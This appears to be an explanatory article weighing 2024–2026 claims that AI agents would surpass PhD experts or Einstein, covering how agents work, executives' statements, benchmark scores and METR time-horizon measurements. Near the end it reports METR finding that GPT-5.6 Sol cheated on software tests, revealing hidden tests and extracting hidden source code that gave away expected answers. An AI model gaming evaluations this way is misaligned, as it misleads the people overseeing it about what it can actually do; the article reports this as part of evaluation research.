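# Agentic AI in 2025 and the claim that it would surpass experts such as Einstein: what the evidence supports

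## The claims of 2025 and what an AI agent is

Agentic artificial intelligence refers to computer systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. Each system is built around a language model, a program like the one behind ChatGPT that produces text in reply to text. During 2024 and 2025, the large AI companies began to sell agents alongside their chatbots. A chatbot answers one message at a time, while an agent can search the web, write and run programs, and keep working for minutes or hours. In the same period, the heads of several of these companies said that their systems already matched people with doctorates, or would soon match or exceed the best scientists alive. Some used Nobel Prize winners as the standard, and others used Albert Einstein.

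Some of the statements concern a product already on sale when the statement was made, and others concern a system that nobody had built. The abilities they describe range from passing examinations to founding a theory. What the systems of 2025 could do is therefore a separate question from whether the forecasts about their successors came true.

### How an agent works

Researchers use "AI agent" to mean a language model that runs in a loop, in which it plans, uses tools such as code or search, reads the results and repeats these steps until it stops. Quartz has defined AI agents more broadly as "software that can complete complex tasks autonomously", which would also cover an autopilot.

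The model is a very large mathematical function. Its developers fit it to an enormous body of text so that, for any passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the passage and runs the function again. All of the model's output is produced this way, including proofs and computer programs. The training text ends at a knowledge cut-off date, and the model has no information about later events unless someone supplies it.

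From late 2024, developers put much more effort into a further stage of training, which teaches the model to reason. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code with tests. The model attempts each problem many times, writing out long working before each answer. The program marks the answers, and training adjusts the model to make the kind of working that succeeded more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, does not require human examples of the working. It does require a quick and reliable way to mark answers, which is one reason mathematics and programming advanced faster than fields where a specialist needs a week to judge a result. Fortune (2025) described Grok 4 as the model with which Elon Musk's company xAI turned its attention to reasoning.

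A model by itself only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, gives it tools, memory and instructions. It adds a list of tools to the model's input and explains how to request one. When the model's output contains such a request, the harness pauses the model, runs the program or fetches the web page, and adds the result to the text. The model then continues from the longer text. In most agents, the model itself stays the same during a task while the text grows. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the harness has to manage what stays. It may save notes in files or have the model write a summary to replace the earlier steps. Any detail missing from the summary is lost unless the agent looks it up again.

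The following example of an agent's run is invented, but the mathematics is real. In 1752 Christian Goldbach suggested to Leonhard Euler that every odd number can be split into a prime and twice a square. This works at first for odd numbers that are not prime: 9 is 7 + 2×1², and 15 is 7 + 2×2². Suppose a user asks an agent whether it works for every such number.

The model first writes a plan to look for an exception below 10,000 and to attempt a proof only if it finds none. It then writes a short program, and the harness runs it and returns nine numbers: 3, 17, 137, 227, 977, 1187, 1493, 5777 and 5993. The first seven are primes, which the question excludes, but the program tested all odd numbers. An agent that stopped here would report a wrong answer. With the output now in its text, the model writes a corrected program, which returns only 5777 (53×109) and 5993 (13×461). A careful agent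 then checks 5777 by a different method, subtracting each of the 53 possible doubled squares and factoring what is left, and finds no prime. It also extends the search to a million and finds no more exceptions. It reports that the suggestion is false, that 5777 is the smallest exception, and that it has not determined whether others exist above a million.

Moritz Stern found both numbers in the nineteenth century, so a correct report would show competent tool use but no discovery. It might not even show competent tool use, because both numbers appear in books and on web pages, and the model could have reproduced them from its training text. Researchers call this problem contamination.

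Correcting mistakes, as happened halfway through the example, matters more as tasks get longer. If an agent has a 99 percent chance of getting each step right and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing a 100-step task correctly is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Working in a loop improves those odds when mistakes produce a visible sign, such as a program that crashes or a list with primes in it. But an agent that misreads a paper often gets no such sign, so every later step builds on the error.

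A harness can also start many agents at once. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability 0.1, at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, about 65 percent. The real gain is usually smaller because copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems. Someone also has to pick out the good attempt, which is easy for a proof that a computer can check but hard for a theory of ageing. When Grok 4 launched, Engadget reported that the single-agent version solved around 40 percent of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and that the multi-agent version, Grok 4 Heavy, solved over 50 percent. BGR's *Musk Unveils 'PhD-Level' Grok 4 AI Following Nazi Chatbot Uproar* (2025) put Grok 4 at around 25 percent on the same exam. Most likely, the 25 percent figure is for the model without tools and the 40 percent figure is for the model with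 them, since a score depends on the harness as well as the model.

### What the company heads said

The comparison with doctorates began before 2025. In June 2024, Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, predicted that the company's AI would reach "PhD-level intelligence", according to Fortune.

The most detailed claim came in October of that year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defined "powerful AI", a term he prefers to "artificial general intelligence". Such a system would be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", so it could prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. The rest of his definition describes an agent. The system would have every interface available to a person working at a computer, take on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory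 equipment. Its owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or on one. Amodei summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He wrote that it "could come as early as 2026", but that it might also take much longer. He does not argue for the date in the essay. He assumes that such systems will arrive reasonably soon and asks what would happen in the five to ten years afterwards.

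Within half a year, the prediction came with fewer qualifications. In its response of 6 March 2025 to a White House request for advice on AI policy, Anthropic (2025) described systems with "intellectual capabilities matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines" that "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In the introduction, it wrote more bluntly that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029. In the summary on its website, Anthropic changed "could" to "we expect", narrowed the window to late 2026 or early 2027, and credited the expectation to Amodei's essay, which does not give that window. As evidence, it cited its own recent releases, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the programming agent Claude Code. At the time, Anthropic was also asking the government for tighter export controls on chips and 50 gigawatts of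 new power for the industry by 2027, among other things.

Amodei repeated the definition word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported that his estimate was then one to two years.

At the launch of Grok 4, in a livestream on 9 July 2025, Musk said that "with respect to academic questions" the model was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions", as quoted in PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025). He conceded that Grok 4 might at times lack common sense and had not yet invented new technologies or discovered new physics, but he said that doing so was "just a matter of time". The remark quoted in TheWrap's *Musk Debuts New ‘Superhuman’ Grok 4 AI Update*, "better than PhD level at everything", does not include the restriction to academic questions.

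He expected Grok to discover useful new technologies "no later than next year", meaning 2026, and said that it "might discover new physics next year", as quoted by BGR. According to TheWrap, he would be "shocked" if the new technologies had not come by the end of 2026. He was firm about new technologies but only raised the possibility of new physics. TheWrap's paraphrase omits this difference and describes AI as on the verge of discovering new physics.

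A month later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, presented GPT-5. Before the launch, he told reporters that GPT-3 had felt to him like a high school student and GPT-4 like a college student, while GPT-5 was the first to feel "like a PhD-level expert" (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). At the launch on 7 August 2025, the phrase became "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything". Value the Markets' *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a potential barometer for whether AI hype is justified* quoted it and reminded readers that OpenAI was trying to raise huge amounts of money. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), promised "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands". But Altman was quick to deny that GPT-5 was artificial general intelligence (Albergotti, 2025, *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*).

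Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, invoked Einstein in December 2024 while promoting *Genesis*, a book on AI that he wrote with Henry Kissinger and Craig Mundie. He told the American broadcaster ABC that every person would have "the equivalent of a polymath in their pocket". He promised the presenter "an Einstein and a Leonardo da Vinci to give you advice on your show", as quoted in Fortune (2024). He gave no date for this, but he said in the same interview that AI systems might begin to do their own research within a year or two, and he imagined a million AI scientists where there had been a thousand human ones. In a PBS transcript, one of the book's authors, apparently Schmidt, gives a rough date, expecting people to have "90 percent of the greatest physicists" in their pockets "in a few years".

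Princeton University (2024) reported that Schmidt, speaking at a Princeton event in November 2024, said AI systems scored 80 or 90 percent on tests of graduate-level knowledge in every field, a breadth no one in the room could match. He named the "agentic revolution" as the next step. In a 2025 talk, he still described agents as language plus memory. According to the organisers' summary, RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*, he said many builders of AI believed the world could be transformed in about three years, but his own estimate was about six.

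### From geniuses to Einsteins

Amodei wrote of "geniuses". Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote instead of Einstein in a March 2025 essay, *The Einstein AI Model*, to argue that current training methods do not produce an Einstein. Schmidt had independently used the name a few months earlier. "Genius" and "Einstein" set different standards, though much of the later argument treats them as synonyms.

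Amodei defines intelligence in a footnote as a general ability to solve problems across domains. He includes creativity, but his first example of what a powerful system could do is to prove theorems that others have already stated. A Nobel Prize fits this problem-solving standard reasonably well. He mentions the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, which is a problem biologists had posed decades earlier.

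Einstein's reputation rests on a different kind of work. By 1904 Hendrik Lorentz had published the equations that convert one observer's measurements of space and time into those of an observer moving relative to the first. In 1905 Einstein derived the same equations from two simple postulates by asking what it means for two distant events to happen at the same time. Few physicists thought this question was part of the problem. A system that could solve any problem it was given might still never have asked that question.

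Amodei claims something close to this for biology. He argues that many more talented and creative researchers could raise the rate of major advances tenfold or more, and he lists the germ theory of disease among such advances. Germ theory was a new way to see illness rather than an answer to a set question. He is more cautious about physics, Einstein's own field. He writes that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and that it is unclear whether superintelligent physicists would do drastically better.

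### Four readings of the claim

"AI will surpass the experts" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the next.

- **Expert answers.** The system answers set questions better than experts do. Evidence would be a higher score than specialists achieve in their own field, on new questions, with the same time and reference works.
- **Expert work.** The system does research tasks as well as professionals. Here an agent and a working scientist might each receive the same raw data and the same two weeks, and judges who did not know which report was whose would rate the agent's at least as highly.
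- **Open problems.** The system solves what the best experts could not. A proof of a conjecture on which specialists had spent years would count, given a check of every step and an honest record of how much people had helped and how many other problems the system had failed to solve.
- **New theory.** The system poses new questions and creates new concepts, as Einstein did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test: give a model only what physicists knew before general relativity and see whether it arrives at the theory.

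Some interpretations of the claim are more ambitious than others, but a system could meet a more ambitious one first. An agent might solve an open problem in mathematics by making thousands of attempts, because a computer can check a proof immediately. The same agent might still do routine laboratory work badly, because experiments take months and their results cannot be checked automatically.

Most of the statements fit easily under one reading or another. Musk limited his claim about Grok 4 to academic questions, so it is a claim about expert answers. Altman's is too, but it is weaker than it sounds, because he described how a conversation with GPT-5 felt and named no task on which the model equalled anyone. Anthropic's submission adds autonomous work over days and weeks, which makes it a claim about expert work. The claims in Amodei's essay extend to open problems in mathematics and nearly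 to new theory in biology.

Two of the claims are harder to classify. Musk did not say whether "new physics" meant a particle that nobody had detected, a solution to a known equation or a successor to relativity. Schmidt's comparison to Einstein is even harder to classify. The name suggests new theory, but the example in the ABC interview is advising a television presenter, which a very well-read assistant could do. The PBS version refers to "discovery capability", which would require more.

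| Statement | System in question | Stated deadline | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024: "country of geniuses" | Future | As early as 2026, perhaps much later | Expert work and open problems; new theory by implication, in biology |
| Schmidt, December 2024: "an Einstein and a Leonardo da Vinci" | Future | None on ABC; "a few years" on PBS | Expert answers in substance, new theory in name |
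| Anthropic, March 2025: "matching or exceeding" Nobel winners | Future | Late 2026 or 2027 | Expert answers and expert work |
| Musk, July 2025: "better than PhD level" | Grok 4, then new | None needed | Expert answers |
| Musk, July 2025: new technologies | Future Grok | End of 2026 | Open problems |
| Musk, July 2025: "might discover new physics" | Future Grok | 2026 | Open problems or new theory |
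| Altman, August 2025: "PhD-level expert in anything" | GPT-5, then new | None needed | Expert answers |

All the claims in the table about systems that existed in 2025 concern expert answers. Musk said that Grok 4 had discovered no new physics, and Anthropic described powerful AI as a major advance beyond the models available then. None of the four men said that a 2025 agent could do what Einstein did. Their larger claims were about later systems, mostly predicted for 2026 or 2027.

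## Examinations with known answers

The phrase "PhD-level" first appeared with a test score in September 2024, three months after Murati's prediction, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) claims that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a set of physics, biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI cautioned that the result meant only that o1 was better at some problems that a person with a doctorate would be expected to solve, not that it was more capable than such a person in all respects. Altman's phrase for GPT-5 a year later omitted both the test and this caveat.

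GPQA is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In this type of examination, a program scores a model by counting how many of its answers match a stored list.

### GPQA and its experts

In November 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 questions written by specialists, with four options each. One sample question asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist clearly distinguish two energy levels. According to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), other specialists who held or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65 percent correctly, or 74 percent after discounting mistakes they identified in retrospect. Skilled people from outside the field scored 34 percent, compared with 25 percent expected from guessing, although they could use the web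 freely and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

Companies usually report scores on the Diamond subset, the 198 questions that both checking specialists answered correctly and most of the outsiders got wrong. This rule removes doubtful questions, but it also means the original experts cannot serve as a baseline, because they answered all the remaining questions correctly by definition. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65 and 34 percent as the human scores on Diamond, but both figures are for the full set of 448 questions.

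A fair comparison on Diamond needs new experts. OpenAI recruited some, and they scored just under 70 percent, according to a report in *Nature* excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page attributes a baseline of 69.7 percent to the GPQA paper, but the number most likely comes from OpenAI's recruits. The text of OpenAI's announcement does not state how many experts it recruited, how long they had or whether they could look things up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capability, requires developers who claim an "expert" baseline to give at least the number of participants, their fields and their qualifications.

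Even a well-documented baseline of this sort compares the model with a group of specialists, because it averages physicists' scores on the physics questions, chemists' scores on the chemistry questions, and so on. Suppose an exam has equal numbers of questions in three fields, and each specialist scores 70 percent in his own field and 34 percent, the outsiders' score, in the other two. A physicist taking the whole exam would score (70 + 34 + 34)/3, or 46 percent. A model that scored 60 percent in every field would outscore each specialist on the whole exam, though not in the specialist's own field.

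OpenAI reported that o1, on single attempts, scored 92.8 percent in physics, 69.2 percent in biology and 64.7 percent in chemistry, for a total of 77.3 percent. Without physics, the total would have been below 70 percent. If the recruited chemists did about as well as the other experts, they outscored o1 in chemistry.

An average also hides how well the best people perform. *TasteVal* (2026) tests how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. At least two people with direct research experience attempt each task after 4 to 16 paid hours of reading, and the best attempt becomes the baseline. If two experts each have a 70 percent chance of answering a GPQA question correctly, and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right 91 percent of the time (1 − 0.3²). By that standard, o1 would have fallen 14 points short, although it easily beat the experts' average. *What's the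 Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) had already concluded that comparisons in language research were so unfair to people that nobody had shown either models or humans to be better.

The best models of 2026 score above both of those baselines. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 95.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard dated 1 September, lists the top three models at 95.45, 95.20 and 94.70 percent. Each question is worth about half a percentage point, so fewer than two questions separate first place from third. The standard error of a 95 percent score on 198 questions is √(0.95 × 0.05/198), or about 1.5 points, which is twice that gap. Vals AI measured 94.44 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost a point less than Artificial Analysis did. The test is saturated, meaning that scores are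 so near the maximum that the order of the models means nothing. Vals AI no longer runs it on new releases.

The settings of a test can matter more than the choice of model. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute ran three models on Diamond. Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes and scored 92.9 percent. GPT-5.1, a successor to the model that Altman called a PhD-level expert, finished in two minutes and scored 65.2 percent, below both the human experts and o1. GPT-5.1 probably wrote out little or no reasoning before answering.

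### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI released a much harder test in January 2025. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 contributors who competed for $500,000 in prizes. The questions include how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports and which syllables in a verse of the Hebrew Bible are closed.

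Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, and the organisers rejected it if the models got it right. More than 70,000 logged attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models had failed, and reviewers with graduate degrees chose the final set from these. The first scores were therefore low, at 2.7 percent for GPT-4o, 8.0 percent for o1 and 13.4 percent for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues concede that the scores were low partly by design. When the researchers asked each model how sure it was, the models usually reported high confidence in wrong answers. This overconfidence is better evidence of weakness than the scores, because the questions were not selected to produce it.

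Phan and colleagues write of a gap between the models and "the expert human frontier", but they publish no human score for the exam. They assume that whoever wrote a question can answer it, but a specialist in bird anatomy would presumably fail the questions on Hebrew.

*AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) reports that by January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro led the exam with 38.3 percent, ahead of GPT-5 at 25.3 percent and Grok 4 at 24.5 percent. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50 percent by the end of 2025. Whether they did depends on the harness, the software used to run the model, since the multi-agent Grok 4 Heavy reportedly passed that mark in July 2025.

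Riemer and Peter attribute the rise to developers "cramming for the exam". Contamination is a real danger because the organisers published all 2,500 questions, and they also kept a private set for this reason. A model that had memorised answers should do clearly better on the public questions than on the private ones, while one that had improved in general should do about equally well on both. The rise in public scores fits either explanation.

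Some of the stored answers are also wrong, and the filter increased their share. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key. The models solve 80 percent of the 950 sound questions, so the filter keeps only 190 of those. It keeps all 50 faulty questions, because a correct answer does not match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5 percent to 21 percent (50 of 240) before any reviewer sees them. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the stored answers to about 29 percent of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. Phan and colleagues opened a public review after the release and list dozens of auditors among the contributors.

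Errors in an exam's answer key limit the score that correct answers can earn. If a tenth of the key is wrong, a candidate who answers every question correctly should score about 90 percent. A model that scored 97 percent would have reproduced many of the errors, most likely because it had access to the key.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of math problems that Epoch AI, a research institute, commissioned from professional mathematicians. Most of the problems are unpublished, and each has an answer that a program can check. When Tier 4, the hardest set, launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. In April 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 35.4 percent for GPT-5.5.

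Epoch AI then audited the benchmark and corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems in Tiers 1 to 4, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. All the models' scores rose, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. A benchmark with a faulty answer key can apparently still show which of two models is better, even when its scores are badly wrong.

The corrected Tier 4, released in June 2026, has 43 problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on it in September and later solved the last problem no AI system had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

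The rise from 5 to 97.6 percent therefore reflects both better models and fewer faulty problems. Most of it came from the models, as a rough calculation shows. If Tier 4 had the same share of errors as the whole benchmark, and every error caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a flawless solver would have scored 58 percent on the old version. GPT-5.5's 35.4 percent would then amount to 61 percent of the sound problems. Even with these assumptions, which exaggerate the effect of the errors, the best score of July 2025 would have been only about 9 percent.

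Contamination is harder to rule out. OpenAI, whose model now has the top score, paid for much of the original benchmark and received many of its unpublished problems with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI as a check.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad avoids contamination by using six new problems every July. Contestants write proofs, and judges mark each one out of seven points rather than matching it to a stored answer.

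In 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced that experimental models had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The official judges marked Google DeepMind's proofs by the rules they used for the human contestants, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's work. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) praises the official marking as an example for future tests, because the judges had refined their practice over decades before any AI system entered.

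Both experimental models missed the hardest problem. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* gives this as a reason the results revealed little, since models already on sale could do a fair part of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored on the best of four attempts at each problem, solved one of medium difficulty and earned significant partial credit on two easier ones.

When companies report their own models' contest results, the test conditions need close attention. In September 2024, OpenAI reported testing a version of o1 on the problems from that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Under the same limits as the contestants, ten hours in total and 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362 points, above the threshold for gold. OpenAI published both scores, but the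 second alone would have given a very different impression of the model.

An Olympiad gold medal shows great skill at difficult problems that someone has already solved. The contestants are secondary-school students, so the medal does not show how an AI system compares with a working mathematician.

### A test without human examiners

Hector Zenil of King's College London objects to all such examinations because they measure a machine against human answers. He told Nautilus (*Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots*, 2026) that he and his colleagues wanted to test the companies' claims of PhD-level intelligence without drawing on human exams. They based their test on compression. For example, a law of planetary motion compresses long tables of observations into a short rule that also predicts the next observation. In mathematics, the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest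 program that produces it.

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), the paper from Zenil's team, gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. It sorted the answers into four classes, shown here for an invented sequence.

| Answer to 0101010101 | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Write "01" five times | Real formula | 1 |
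| Put a 1 in places 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 | List of positions | 1/10 |
| Write "0101010101" | Copy | 1/100 |
| Anything that gives a different sequence | Incorrect | 0 |

The score is φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100, where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of answers in the three correct classes, and each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows as the answers in that class become simpler relative to the sequences. GPT-4.5 scored highest among the language models, with 0.042 out of 1. All its answers were lists of positions (ρ₂ = 1), with δ₂ = 0.419. GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 got every sequence wrong and scored zero. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that newer models have become worse at abstraction while improving on human examinations.

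The zeros are weak evidence for that conclusion. An older Gemini model copied out every sequence and scored 0.008, so under this rule a model that only copies scores higher than one that looks for a real formula and makes a mistake. A zero could therefore reflect either a decline in ability or a change in how the models try to answer. Copying is also the best possible answer for many sequences, because simple counting shows that fewer than one in 500 sequences of zeros and ones can have a description ten or more digits shorter. An agent that could run its own formula would notice a mismatch and try again, but the researchers tested models without external memory.

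The team's own method, which also supplies the measure of complexity, has the perfect score of 1.000 in the ranking. There is no human score, and the researchers do not necessarily expect people to do well. They excluded whole-number sequences from the ranking because the models did much better on them, probably by recognising famous sequences from the training data. This is a sensible precaution against contamination, though a mathematician would also begin by checking whether a sequence was already known.

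Zenil has since partly changed his view. He told Nautilus that the researchers who expect intelligence to come from pattern matching and more data were "more right than I believed at the beginning". He credits recent proofs by AI systems to language models working with symbolic programs, the combination his paper recommends.

### What a high score establishes

The examinations are good evidence for the first reading of the claim, which concerns expert answers, but only within a narrow range. By late 2025, at least one model was more reliable than the average specialist in the field at answering graduate-level science questions that have short, fixed answers. By September 2026, several models were, and no single person could match them across physics, chemistry and biology. Musk's claim for Grok 4 covered every subject, which went well beyond this evidence. GPQA covers only those three subjects.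 Humanity's Last Exam covers over a hundred, but it has no human score for comparison, and Grok 4 without tools got about three-quarters of it wrong.

Riemer and Peter argue that a student who passes the bar exam will probably make a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job, but that for a model the test "measures only performance on the test itself". This is too strong as a general rule, since researchers can give a model the job and see how it does. But the exam result cannot replace that trial on the job, and Phan and colleagues wrote at the outset that a high score on their exam would not by itself suggest that a model could do independent research.

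No exam of this kind can test the fourth reading, new theory, however hard its questions are. The rules of Humanity's Last Exam require an unambiguous answer that specialists accept, and they forbid open-ended questions. Somebody must therefore have asked each question already, and the answer must fit the concepts that specialists already use. A physics exam in 1904 might have asked why no experiment could detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that physicists believed carried light. The expected answer would have been Lorentz's, that moving bodies contract by just enough to hide the effect. A candidate who wrote that the ether was superfluous, and that observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time, would have got no marks.

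## Tests of long tasks

The second reading of the claim concerns expert work, meaning jobs that take hours or months and require planning, trying things and fixing mistakes. METR, a nonprofit research organisation, introduced the best-known measure for such jobs, the time horizon, in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes to do the work.

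### From task times to a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time a tester needed.

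The first version of the suite had 170 tasks. They took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). For example, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. A program scores every result.

Next, an agent attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as tasks get longer:

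ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and β measures how steeply success falls each time the length doubles. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 percent horizon. METR finds the 80 percent horizon on the same curve, at the length where p is 0.8.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A model with a two-hour horizon has a better than even chance on some two-hour tasks and a worse chance on others. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running more copies would therefore help only with the tasks that had mixed results.

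METR compares the people it times to new hires or freelancers, because they start each task without knowing the project. Someone already working on it would often need less time. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the sample is very small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic because they involve no other people and rarely penalize mistakes. He concludes that the measure has almost no substance. This conclusion is too strong for comparisons between models, which all attempt the same tasks. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, but the growth rate would be unaffected. But an error that grew with task length would distort the growth rate, and the longest tasks have the weakest human data.

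### Readings since early 2025

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and measured many of the models again. The table gives the 50 percent horizons, with 95 percent confidence intervals for some.

| Model | Release or test | Old suite | New suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min (32 to 106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min (74 to 201) |
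| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 min | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min (110 to 1,268) | 320 min (170 to 729) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 h (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | | at least 16 h |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | | 11.3 h to over 270 h |

The values for models up to Opus 4.5 predate March 2026, when METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated its horizon estimates for recent models by up to about a fifth.

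Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic cited in March 2025 as evidence that Nobel-level systems were coming, had a time horizon of one hour. GPT-5, which Altman called a "PhD-level expert in anything", had a horizon of between two and three and a half hours, but only 25 minutes at an 80 percent success rate, according to the forum post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These are respectable results in software engineering, but they fall well short of the days or weeks of autonomous work that Anthropic was predicting.

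METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the starting year. The horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Part of the apparent acceleration comes from METR's switch to a new set of tasks, because the old set gave a doubling time of 109 days for the period since 2024. The new set lowered the horizon estimates for GPT-4 by 35 to 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper.

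By spring 2026 the models were succeeding at most of the tasks in the suite, and METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that. Only five of the 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or longer, and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that David Rein of METR has warned readers to take the description "extremely noisy" literally.

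In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated such attempts, and endorsed neither figure.

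In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which used much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress remained exponential on some tasks that a program can check. The failed designs matter more than this progress for the comparison with Einstein, because designing an evaluation requires deciding what is worth measuring.

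### A worked example

On the old suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. At 27 minutes the odds of success are 0.8/0.2, or 4 to 1, and 289 minutes is log₂(289/27) = 3.42 doublings longer. The slope is therefore

β = ln 4 / 3.42 = 0.405 per doubling.

Since e^(−0.405) is about 0.67, the odds fall by a third each time the task gets twice as long. A 40-hour task, one working week, is log₂(2,400/289) = 3.05 doublings beyond the 50 percent horizon, which gives

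p = 1 / (1 + e^(0.405 × 3.05)) ≈ 0.22.

By this estimate, the agent would complete a week's work about one time in five, a surprisingly high rate for tasks eight times longer than the horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a different model, in which the agent has a constant risk of failure for every minute the task would take a person. Its success rate would then halve with every additional 289 minutes, falling to 0.3 percent at 40 hours. But this model fits Opus 4.5 poorly, because it would put the 80 percent horizon at 93 minutes rather than 27.

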